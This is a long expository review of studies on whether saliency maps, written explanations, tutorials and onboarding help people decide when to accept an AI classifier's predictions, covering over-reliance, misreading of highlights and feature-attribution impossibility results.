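This formula reproduces Lai and Tan's results. For the group that saw the label and a heatmap, a is 0.87, c is 0.794 and w is 0.741, which gives the observed 72.5%. This group scored 10.6 points higher than people who saw only the label. According to the formula, following correct predictions more often added 12.4 points, and following wrong ones more often subtracted 1.8 points.

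The classifier in the tutorial study was right on 86.3% of reviews. Suppose that people follow 80% of its correct predictions and 65% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is then

0.863 × 0.80 + 0.137 × 0.35 = 0.738, or 73.8%.

The two shares are illustrative, but the result is realistic. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in that study reached 74.0% accuracy with the model's help.

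In 1,000 reviews, these people would catch 48 of the model's 137 errors but reject 173 of its correct predictions. Even if they caught all 137 errors, rejecting those 173 correct predictions would hold their accuracy to 82.7%, below the 86.3% they would get by accepting every prediction. To beat the model, people have to reject more wrong predictions than correct ones.

The table compares several ways to improve on 73.8%. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

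| Change | Assisted accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| People catch 45% of the model's errors instead of 35% | 75.2% | 1.4 points |
| People catch about 68% of the errors | 78.3% | 4.5 points |
| The model is right 96.3% of the time instead of 86.3% | 78.3% | 4.5 points |
| People follow about 85% of correct predictions instead of 80% | 78.3% | 4.5 points |
| People catch every error | 82.7% | 8.9 points |
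| People follow every prediction | 86.3% | 12.5 points |

Making the model ten points more accurate raises people's accuracy as much as nearly doubling the share of model errors they catch. The better model adds only 4.5 points because people don't always follow it. When a wrong prediction becomes a correct one, their chance of being right on that review rises from 35% to 80%. The real gain could be smaller, since the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to spot.

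The smallest change in behaviour that gains 4.5 points is to follow correct predictions slightly more often. People can do this without understanding the model, by accepting more of its predictions, whether right or wrong.

Catching errors is hard partly because errors are rare. A person should reject a prediction only if it is more likely to be wrong than right, and this classifier makes about 6.3 correct predictions for each wrong one. A warning sign is therefore worth acting on only if it is more than 6.3 times as common among wrong predictions as among correct ones. The people in the example reject wrong predictions only 1.75 times as often as correct ones. In Lai and Tan's group that saw the label and heatmap, the ratio was about 1.3, and only around 16% of the predictions people rejected were wrong.

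Studies could also easily miss the benefit of a useful tutorial. If it taught people to catch 45% of the model's errors instead of 35%, their overall accuracy would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. If scores varied as much as they seem to when highlights are shown, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Counting how many wrong predictions people reject would be more efficient, although someone who judges 20 reviews sees fewer than three wrong predictions.

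### The colours already contain most of the answer

For a linear model, signed highlights and the predicted label give much the same information. In the toy hotel review, the red words have a total weight of 2.1 and the green ones −1.5, so a reader who could add up the shades would get 0.6 and conclude that the model's answer is "deceptive". The model's total is 0.7, which includes the constant and the words too light to highlight. A reader who has already seen the label therefore learns little more about the model's answer from the colours.

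If so, adding either display to the other should change little. In the tutorial study, Lai and colleagues tested one direction by adding labels to signed highlights. They expected this to help, but found no significant gain. The people with signed highlights got only about 70% right, so they were not simply copying the model. But if they had struggled to work out the model's answer from the colours, seeing the label should have helped them a good deal. More likely, they could tell roughly what the model had predicted and often disagreed with it.

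The tutorial study had no group with a label and no highlights, so it could not test whether highlights help once the label is shown. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a pilot experiment in which three groups of 50 crowd workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Every group saw a linear classifier's predicted label and its confidence in that label. One group also saw the words that counted most towards the predicted label highlighted, and another saw the words for both labels highlighted in different colours. Neither kind of highlight significantly changed the workers' accuracy.

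Signed highlights show how evenly the evidence is balanced, which a label doesn't. When red and green nearly cancel out, the model is less sure of its answer and usually more likely to be wrong. But everyone in the pilot also had a confidence score, which gives the same information in a single number.

Unsigned highlights are not redundant in this way. But when they appeared beside a label in Lai and Tan's experiment, most of their benefit probably came from persuasion, as the results for random highlights suggest.

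Tutorials also overlap with the model's labels. Their examples teach people some of the classifier's patterns, and Lai and colleagues describe the guidelines, too, as observations derived from a machine-learning model. Someone who learns that "Chicago" suggests a fake review will recognise some fakes they would otherwise have missed. But the classifier also relies on "Chicago", so it will usually have labelled those reviews correctly. The lesson therefore helps a person who works alone but adds little for someone who can see the label.

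Training can even make people repeat the model's mistakes. Suppose a real guest writes about a trip to Chicago with her husband, and the classifier calls her review deceptive because it contains the words "Chicago" and "husband." An untrained reader might have believed her, but a reader who has learned to treat those words as signs of a fake has a reason to agree with the wrong label. No experiment has measured how often this happens, but it would explain how training could raise accuracy by five points when people work without the model's predictions and by much less when they see them.

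### Why a wrong prediction can look right

The map of the guest's review would not reveal the mistake, because "Chicago" is just as red when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. To see that the word is misleading, the reader would need other evidence that the guest had stayed at the hotel.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give two reasons why explanations seldom help people correct a model. One is that a model can make a mistake for a believable reason. Their example is a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The model labels the review positive and highlights the opening. The highlighted sentences are positive, so they reassure the reader, who may not read to the end.

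The other reason is that a model can be right even when its explanation is bad. In the age-guessing experiment, for example, the random maps appeared beside normal predictions. A reader who notices a bad explanation may reject a correct answer. Even a reader who avoids this mistake learns only that the explanation is no help, and still has to work out the answer themselves.

Maps can expose a mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights an artifact outside the lung. Anyone who knows that the evidence should be in the lung has good reason to doubt that diagnosis, but readers of hotel reviews have no comparable rule about where the evidence should be.

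### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them check whether the answer is correct. In their main example, an AI system reports whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the system draws its route, they can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

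Computer scientists know many problems like this, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For instance, it can take a very long time to find a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but a person can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

An explanation can let a person check only part of a model's answer. If a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, that route fails, but the maze may still have another one. Fok and Weld expect that a drawing of 90% of the route would still help, because it would save most of the work. If the question were which of three exits is closest, they expect a route to just one exit would not help, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two.

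Highlights can also let people check an answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the system answers "Ulm", it can highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. That sentence is enough to settle the question. The highlights on the film review look the same, but a few positive sentences cannot settle whether a whole review is positive.

Fake reviews are at the far end of this scale. Lai and Tan point out that someone could copy a genuine review and post it as their own, making the same text deceptive. No reader could tell the two apart using an explanation based only on the text. Most fakes are not copies, but the example shows that the text of a review cannot prove who wrote it.

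This argument also implies a limit on what training in map reading can achieve. A linear classifier's map already shows faithfully how the model reached its answer, but even someone who read it perfectly would not know whether the answer was correct. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than whether people can check the answer. They would prefer an explanation unrelated to how the model worked, as long as it helped people check the answer.

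To support their argument, they list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people check the model's answer in five of these, and in all five, people and the model together did better than either did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. They judge that checking was not possible in 21 others, and they find no complementary performance there. The remaining three did show complementary performance, but people who saw only the prediction and the model's confidence achieved it too.

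This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. Some of their entries are also disputable. They count a study of quiz questions as showing complementary performance, but Bansal and colleagues list it among those that don't, because its AI system outperformed top trivia players. They also list Nguyen and colleagues' experiments as showing no complementary performance, although people given maps of ordinary ImageNet photographs did better than the classifier's own confidence rule.

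Still, the argument fits the hotel experiments well. If it is right, training should help more in tasks where a map marks evidence that people can check, and researchers could test this.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

A map that doesn't help people check an answer can still make them more willing to accept it. Suppose that it makes them follow correct and wrong predictions x points more often. Accuracy then changes by

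a·x − (1 − a)·x = (2a − 1)·x

If people follow a model's predictions ten percentage points more often, whether those predictions are right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 7.3 points when the model is right 86.3% of the time, but by only two points when it is right 60% of the time. An explanation that merely persuades people to follow the model can therefore look very useful in an experiment with an accurate model.

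Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used models that were more accurate than people. In a study of income prediction, people alone got 65% right, the AI alone 75%, and people with the AI 73%. In a nutrition study, the figures were 46%, 75% and 74%. Explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone was still more accurate.

Their own experiments, with 1,626 participants, used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the LSAT questions. In every condition with AI help, people and the AI together did better than either alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing just the AI's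 prediction and confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

Highlighting words for both labels may do less harm than highlighting words for only one. In the beer pilot, people who saw only the words supporting the predicted label did slightly better when the prediction was right but worse when it was wrong. The effect was weaker when the display also marked words for the opposite label, perhaps because people noticed the evidence against the prediction. Bansal and colleagues tried showing highlights for both labels only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

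Over-reliance means following a wrong prediction, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people tell good advice from bad. Attempts to improve this ability helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six. All but two of the experiments used novices.

Fok and Weld think terms like "over-reliance" can be unfair to people because they depend on a decision's outcome. Two identical loan applications may get the same prediction, but one borrower may repay and the other default. Accepting the advice would then count as right in one case and as over-reliance in the other. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right. By that standard, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones should nearly always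 accept the classifier's answer, and most of the "over-reliance" in the hotel studies was sensible.

### Highlights beside a prediction about tutoring

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured separately how highlights affected over-reliance and under-reliance. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor's message praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort. Everyone first studied guidelines and worked examples, then judged 20 messages with each of five displays. The AI's prediction was right on 16 of the 20.

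The researchers prompted GPT-4, a language model, to highlight the parts of each message that it classified as good praise and to give a written explanation, so the highlights were not feature attributions. The figures in the table are averages over all 95 participants.

| Shown with the message | Accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 76.3% | 47.4% |
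| Prediction | 72.3% | 83.0% | 29.2% |
| Prediction and highlights | 73.5% | 85.0% | 27.6% |
| Prediction and written reasoning | 73.7% | 86.5% | 22.6% |
| All three | 74.9% | 87.9% | 22.1% |

Highlights had no significant effect on over-reliance, under-reliance or overall accuracy. Written reasoning didn't significantly change overall accuracy either, but it made people follow the AI significantly more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both kinds of explanation took time. People spent about six seconds on a message with only the prediction, and about twice as long when highlights were added.

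These highlights should have been easier to check than those on hotel reviews, because everyone had learned what good praise looks like. But the messages were presumably easy to judge without help, so the highlights may have added little to what people could see for themselves.

The top row suggests another reason why people struggle to correct a model. The AI's mistakes were mostly on messages that people also found hard. Without any help, participants got 76.3% of the messages right where the AI was right, but only 47.4% where it was wrong. Seeing the AI's wrong predictions lowered that 47.4% to 29.2%.

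Training and experience did not solve this problem. Without help, the tutors were no more accurate than the online workers, and when shown the AI's predictions, they tended to be less accurate. The tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions but also rejected more of its correct ones, which were four times as common.

### One step at a time

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had the same people answer each question alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then again after seeing an explanation, to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. Most experiments show different displays to different people. The 27 participants, all master's students, solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes.

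| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by almost 13 points. The explanation did not raise it further, but it made people significantly more confident. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. So the explanations neither helped people catch mistakes nor noticeably persuaded them to accept more answers.

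These figures combine two kinds of explanation. Half of the session used heatmaps, which showed how much the model's score changed when a program covered each part of a panel, and the other half used reasoning written by a language model. With only 27 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, and people who have just answered a question twice may be reluctant to change their answer.

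A second experiment with 100 students tested the two kinds of explanation separately. Each group of 20 solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. The group without help got 24.6% right, and the four groups that saw the AI's predictions got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding heatmaps, written reasoning or the AI's probabilities for each option did not significantly improve scores over showing the prediction alone. Groups of 20 are small, but a large benefit from heatmaps would probably have shown up.

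Heatmaps might fail here because the puzzles depend on rules that connect the panels, such as adding one shape in each column. A heatmap can mark the shapes that mattered to the model, but it can't show the rule, and people need the rule to check the answer.

### When written reasons helped

Written explanations did help in Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, in which 80 students answered ten LSAT questions. The AI was again right on six. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw reasoning from ChatGPT-5, a more recent language model, got 72.5%.

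These questions have more than two options, so someone who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. The formula therefore has to count an error as caught only when the person replaces it with the correct answer. With the written reasoning, people followed 89.2% of the AI's correct answers instead of 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes instead of 27.5%. About 16 points of the gain came from following more correct answers and eight from correcting more mistakes.

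We would expect this from Fok and Weld's argument if the reasoning helped people check each answer. A reader can compare each step of an argument with the question and may notice one that doesn't follow. But presenting the explanation as an argument was not enough by itself. Arguments written by experts, which Cohen and colleagues took from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, raised accuracy only to 55.5%, significantly less than ChatGPT-5's reasoning did. Even with that reasoning, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

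Written reasons were less useful for predictions that people couldn't check. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people short descriptions of real individuals and asked them to predict either income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Three quarters also saw its explanation, which was text rather than a saliency map and was written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

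Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style had no significant effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

An explanation of why a student is likely to pass can mention study time and past failures, but these don't determine the result, so a reader can agree with every reason and still be unable to tell that this particular student failed. Similarly, the words highlighted in a hotel review give the reader little way to tell when the model's answer is wrong.

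## Why do people misread maps, and how much can practice correct?

People can misread what a saliency map shows. They can also read it correctly but draw a conclusion about the model that the map doesn't support. Practice might correct misreading, but it can't add information that the map lacks.

### Long words look more important

The hotel experiments measured what people decided when they saw highlights, but not whether they interpreted the highlights as intended. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) measured that interpretation. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each read 150 short review sentences, with the words in shades of red that supposedly showed their influence on a model judging sentiment. Workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

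A program assigned the colours at random instead of taking them from a real model. So if people rated long words higher than short words of the same shade, the difference had to come from the reader. A statistical model separated the effect of the colour from the effects of the word and the sentence.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, once with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and once in English with 60 people and real maps made with Integrated Gradients. In the original study, colour had by far the largest effect on people's ratings, so they mostly read the map as intended, but several other features also affected the ratings.

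| Feature | Effect on rated importance | Where the effect was significant |
|---|---|---|
| Longer word | Higher, up to about eight letters in English | All three studies |
| Longer sentence | Lower | Both studies with random colours |
| Later in the session | Higher | Both studies with random colours |
| Other words in the sentence are darker | Lower | Both English studies |
| Strongly positive or negative word | Higher | First English study |
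| Capital letters | Higher | German study |

A word's position in the sentence and its grammatical role mattered only in the German study.

People probably misread maps for several reasons. A long word can look more important because it gets a bigger patch of colour. A medium red looks strong among pale words and weak among dark ones, and some workers wrote that they had compared the shades within a sentence. The effect of sentiment suggests that people partly rated how important they themselves would have found the word. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

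Discounting a coloured word because it seems irrelevant is a problem with the hotel classifier, which relies on words such as "be" and "that". Readers who do this ignore the information the map was supposed to show them.

The other biases probably matter less for decisions. Someone who slightly overrates "bathroom" because it is a long word will still usually reach the same verdict on a review. The studies didn't test this, since nobody had to make a decision with the maps. They show that people rate equally coloured words differently, but not how far off those ratings are, because no shade has a correct rating.

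### Words in phrases

Maps usually colour each word separately, but people read in phrases. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 workers to rate words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, and again found that longer words seemed more important. They also tested whether the colour of a neighbouring word affected a word's rating.

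The shade of a neighbouring word changed how important a word seemed, and the direction of the change depended on whether the two words belonged to the same phrase. In a phrase like "New York", a dark "New" made a medium-red "York" seem more important, and a pale "New" made it seem less important. When the neighbouring word was not part of the same phrase, the effect reversed, and a dark neighbour made the word seem less important.

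These results come from the 64 workers who saw random colours. The other 36 saw maps made with SHAP, which divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features. Both effects also appeared in this group, but within phrases they came from the word on the right. Neighbouring words therefore clearly had some influence, but the exact pattern is uncertain.

This blending is an error when the model is a linear classifier, because "my" has the same weight whether or not "husband" is beside it. A reader who sees "my husband" as one red phrase may overrate "my" next to "husband" and underrate it elsewhere.

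### How the map is drawn

An image saliency map is a grid of numbers that can be drawn in different ways. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) showed the same Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines, or masks that displayed only the areas above a cut-off. The 90 participants were split evenly among the three styles, and each worked through 60 maps.

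For every map, participants saw nine versions in the same style, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and picked those that captured an outlined object in the photograph. All nine came from the same numbers, so someone unaffected by these differences would have accepted all of them or none. On average, participants accepted 3.6 of the nine when the map spilled over the object's edges and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object.

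People tolerated spillover most in contour maps (4.2 versions accepted) and heatmaps (3.9), and less in masks (2.6). With contours and heatmaps, the number accepted also rose about twice as fast as the overlap between map and object improved. Zhao and colleagues think people used the shading to ignore the fainter areas, which is impossible with a mask.

Ignoring faint areas is reasonable, but readers who do so could miss a spurious cue, such as the snow behind the wolves. This is only a possibility, because Zhao and colleagues asked how well maps fitted objects, not what the model had relied on. They chose ambiguous maps because they expected that the way a map is drawn would matter little when it clearly fits or misses the object.

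### Maps that look right

People may also judge a map by whether they would have marked the same things. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) studied this. Participants read a short passage, a question and an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, then decided whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

Some participants saw highlights that other people had made to justify the answer. Others saw machine highlights for BERT's answer, made with Integrated Gradients or with conservative LRP, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer. The machine highlights showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people marked. One group saw only the answer marked in the passage, and another saw no highlights.

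| Highlights in the passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| The answer only | 71.7% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |

The differences are not statistically significant. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, who each judged eight answers, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect modest effects. There is no sign that highlights helped, even though readers could check each answer against the passage. The passages, at 125 to 175 words, may have been too short for highlights to save much searching.

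Participants' opinions of the highlights did not match their results. They rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than those from Integrated Gradients, but the group with Integrated Gradients had the highest accuracy. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38), partly because the study was designed so that half of the AI's answers were wrong, and distrust helps in that case. Across all nine groups, including four that tested written explanations, people accepted 95% of the correct answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones.

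Pafla and colleagues suggest that people are prone to "explanation confirmation bias." When a map marks the words they expected, it seems like a good explanation, so they look no further. The researchers noticed the same reaction in themselves when they inspected the machine maps before the study. They speculate that the Integrated Gradients maps looked odd enough that people went back to the passage, and people with those maps did take longer than people with human highlights. But the researchers didn't test for this bias directly, and the accuracy results are too uncertain to confirm it.

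If the bias is real, training that shows only correct predictions, as the hotel tutorial did, could make it worse.

### What a map leaves out

Even someone who reads a map perfectly may be unable to tell what the model would do if the input changed. Suppose three models score a review by how often it contains the word "I", and a higher score means "more likely deceptive". The review contains "I" four times, and Integrated Gradients compares it with a blank text. The scores are invented.

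| Model | Score with no "I" | Score with four | Attribution of "I" | Score with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

With one feature, the attribution must equal the review's score minus the blank text's score. This difference is the same for models A and B, so both get the same dark red "I". But adding another "I" raises model A's deception score and lowers model B's, which peaks at a lower count and then falls. Adding an "I" also changes model C's score, even though model C gets no highlight.

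Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their result covers attribution methods with two properties. One is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some baseline cases:

Σ_j attribution_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

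The other property is linearity, which requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose someone sees the attributions and must say whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues score any rule for answering by its worst result among models whose output would rise and its worst result among models whose output would fall. A coin toss gets 50% on each, and they show that no rule based only on the attributions is guaranteed to do better. The same is true of judging whether the output depends on the feature at all near this case, which is what someone looking for a spurious cue wants to know.

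The theorem depends on some assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the case in question, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the question is about. A black image or an empty text normally meets this condition.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the case, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

Linear models don't meet the second condition, so the theorem can't explain why people learned so little from the hotel classifier's maps. It does apply to Integrated Gradients maps of BERT or an image network. It doesn't apply to simple gradients when the change to the input is extremely small, but deleting a word or covering a horse's legs is not a small change.

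The guarantee also has to hold for every model in a very large family, including strange ones. A particular network may behave more predictably, and someone who has observed its behavior knows more about it than the map shows. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets of tables and images, so the problem isn't confined to models invented for a proof.

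Correlated features cause another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no full ranking of their importance can be both faithful to the model and stable. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If "my" and "husband" usually appear together, one classifier may rely mainly on "my" while an equally accurate one relies mainly on "husband". Someone who has learned the first classifier's map may have to start again when the developers retrain that classifier.

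Training can teach people not to draw conclusions that a map doesn't support. That would be useful, because a reader who knows that a pale word may still matter is less likely to declare a model free of bias. But they need another source of information to find out how the model responds to that word.

### Better displays and more practice

Changing the display can correct some misreadings. In their third study, Schuff and colleagues compared ordinary highlights with two alternatives. One was a bar chart above the sentence, which gave every word the same space regardless of its length. The bar chart almost eliminated the effect of word length.

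The other alternative kept the colours but adjusted them. A program used the ratings from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones darker. This removed the drift in ratings over the session. But it introduced a new distortion from word length, about as bad as the old one, even though the program was supposed to correct for length.

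Neither display corrected most of the other biases. Even when the bars had a fixed top and bottom, people still judged words relative to the rest of the sentence, which surprised the researchers. The study measured only ratings, so it is unknown whether either display would help people make better decisions. Bars are still an easy way to help readers compare words more accurately.

Practice alone is less promising. Schuff and colleagues left out a training phase to see how people's reading changed. In English, ratings were still rising after 150 sentences, while in German they levelled off about halfway through. People apparently needed to see many colours before they settled on how to use the scale, and ten worked examples, as in the hotel tutorials, may be too few for that. Settling on a way to use the scale did not necessarily make their readings correct, though, and participants never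 found out what number each colour represented.

Feedback could supply that number. The program that draws a map has a value for every word, so a short drill could ask people to rate a word and then show them its value. This might correct the effects of length and neighbouring words, because there is a definite answer to learn, but it could not correct for what the map leaves out.

For that, people need feedback on the model's behaviour, which helped in the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues when maps did not. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend gathering similar evidence by running the model many times on changed inputs and looking at the results, instead of using complicated attributions.

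### Letting people test the model

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, let people run such tests themselves. In one task, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. They could delete any word to see how the model's prediction changed, adjust how many words it highlighted, and look up each word's weight. In two other tasks, they predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years, and could change details such as the defendant's age or number of earlier arrests.

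Each task had 1,296 participants in six equal groups. The control group saw two examples and then worked alone. The others trained on five or six examples, with either ordinary highlights or the interactive version. In a quiz after each example, they had to name one feature that counted for the prediction and one that counted against it. In the test, some of the trained groups worked alone, and others saw the predicted label with ordinary or interactive highlights.

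The interactive version did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks, and it did not make people less likely to follow wrong predictions. For the biographies, help during the test raised accuracy, but static highlights beside the label worked about as well as interactive ones. In the two tasks about defendants, no two groups differed significantly, so training with a quiz had no detectable benefit over two plain examples. People in the interactive groups took about 12 minutes, compared with seven for the others. In the defendant tasks, they were more likely to call the help useful.

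Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of training. Two of the groups, with 216 people each, saw the predicted label and ordinary highlights during the test. One had trained with the interactive version and the other with static highlights, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Interactive training therefore did not add much to static training when the predicted label was shown. It is still unclear whether either kind was better than no training, because every group that saw labels had trained.

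All three models were linear, so the listed weights already showed what deleting a word would do, which probably made interaction less useful. Editing the text should teach people more about a neural network than about a linear model, but people who edited reviews in Arora and colleagues' study were still poor at guessing BERT's answers.

People may not know which tests to run. Before the main experiments, Liu and colleagues watched 15 students try the interactive version. Some used it only when prompted, and others played with it at length. One student understood how it worked but didn't know what to do with it, and asked for examples.

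Free exploration can also lead people to the wrong features. In the pretrial task, participants with the interactive version were less likely to say they had relied on earlier convictions, one of the best predictors, and more likely to name age and type of offence. In the reoffending task, they more often named race and sex. Race was among the three features most closely related to the outcome in those data, so naming it isn't purely a sign of prejudice. Being able to change a defendant's race and see how the prediction changes may also draw attention to it.

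### Cases unlike the training data

Liu and colleagues also gave people a better chance to correct the model by making half of the test cases unlike its training data. In the two tasks about defendants, the model had trained only on people in their mid-twenties or older, and the unfamiliar cases involved younger defendants. In the biography task, the unfamiliar biographies were shorter than those it had trained on.

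| Task | People alone, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On unfamiliar cases, people with help came closer to the model's accuracy, and in the two tasks about defendants some groups scored slightly higher than the model. None of these higher scores was a statistically significant improvement on the model's, and much of the change came from the model being less accurate on unfamiliar cases. A model barely better than chance makes many errors, but people had no reliable way to find them, with or without interactive maps.

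### Giving reasons for each feature

In the think-aloud sessions, participants could read a map correctly and still be misled by it. One student learned in training that a missed court date counted towards a violation, then overruled the model whenever that one feature suggested the opposite prediction. Another saw that a violent offence counted towards keeping the terms of release, and thought it should count against it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing a serious charge may be more careful because the consequences could be dire, but participants struggled to think of such a reason.

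A sentence of explanation beside the feature might have stopped that student from dismissing it. Students in the hotel tutorials, who could not see why particular words mattered, had also asked for explanations. But a plausible explanation can also make a wrong prediction more convincing, as written reasoning did in the tutoring experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues. An explanation would have to cover when a pattern fails as well as why it usually holds, and there may be no explanation for why a word like "be" matters.

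## Does teaching people where a model fails work better?

Training in reading saliency maps teaches people which parts of an input influence a model's prediction. After this training, someone may know that the hotel classifier counts "Chicago" towards "deceptive" but still not know when to overrule it. Onboarding, which people take before they start working with a model, teaches them when to rely on it. For the hotel classifier, the lesson might be to ignore the model when a guest compares Chicago with another city, provided that its mistakes are concentrated in such reviews.

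In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a theory of how people learn from examples when to defer to a classifier, and built a course on it. They preferred examples to a list of guidelines because experts have to write the guidelines, and there is no standard way to do that.

### How examples could change a person's habits

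In the theory, a person either leaves a case to the AI or decides it alone. Before any teaching, they have some habit, such as leaving a case to the AI when they feel unsure. Each example they study changes this habit, but only for similar cases. The examples that matter for a new case z are

B(z) = {i : K(z, z_i) > γ_i}

where K(z, z_i) is the similarity between the new case and example i, and γ_i is the cut-off that the person sets for that example. Every example in B(z) casts a vote for using or ignoring the AI, weighted by its similarity. If B(z) is empty, the person falls back on their habit.

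Suppose someone has seen the AI fail on a question about a footballer and succeed on one about a singer, and only counts an example if its similarity to a new question passes a cut-off of 0.6. A question about a footballer who made a record has a similarity of 0.8 to the first example and 0.7 to the second. Both examples count, but the person ignores the AI because the question is more similar to the one it got wrong. A question about volcanoes resembles neither example, so the person falls back on habit. The cut-off matters a lot, because someone who sets it too low might stop trusting the AI on all athletes after one mistake about a footballer.

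To choose examples, a program first works out whether the person or the AI is likely to do better on each practice case. It then repeatedly adds the example that would most reduce the person's errors, along with the cut-off the person should learn. In the strictest version, every case within the cut-off must call for the same decision. That version is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in errors. SP-LIME has the same guarantee, but it selects examples to cover the model's vocabulary rather than to correct people's decisions about when to use the model.

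The method works well on simulated people who learn exactly as the theory assumes. In one test, a simulated person recognised six of ten image classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, while the classifier was right about 90% of the time. Teaching with four examples raised their combined accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%. In another simulation, most of the benefit disappeared when the program had no information about where the person made mistakes. A course designer may therefore need data about the learners as well as the model.

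Real people don't announce their cut-offs, so Mozannar and colleagues tried to influence them. Their course has four steps for each example:

1. The learner answers a question or leaves it to the AI.
2. The learner finds out the correct answer and what the AI answered.
3. The learner sees two more examples, which show roughly where the region begins and ends, and ten words that are typical of it.
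4. The learner writes a rule in their own words about when to trust the AI.

### Learning which topics an AI gets wrong

To test the course, Mozannar and colleagues gave 150 Mechanical Turk workers questions about passages from Wikipedia. They had planned to use one of the best question-answering models of the time, but found only a few small groups of questions where it tended to fail, so they used a simulated AI instead. The questions were divided into 11 topics, such as films or football, and the simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

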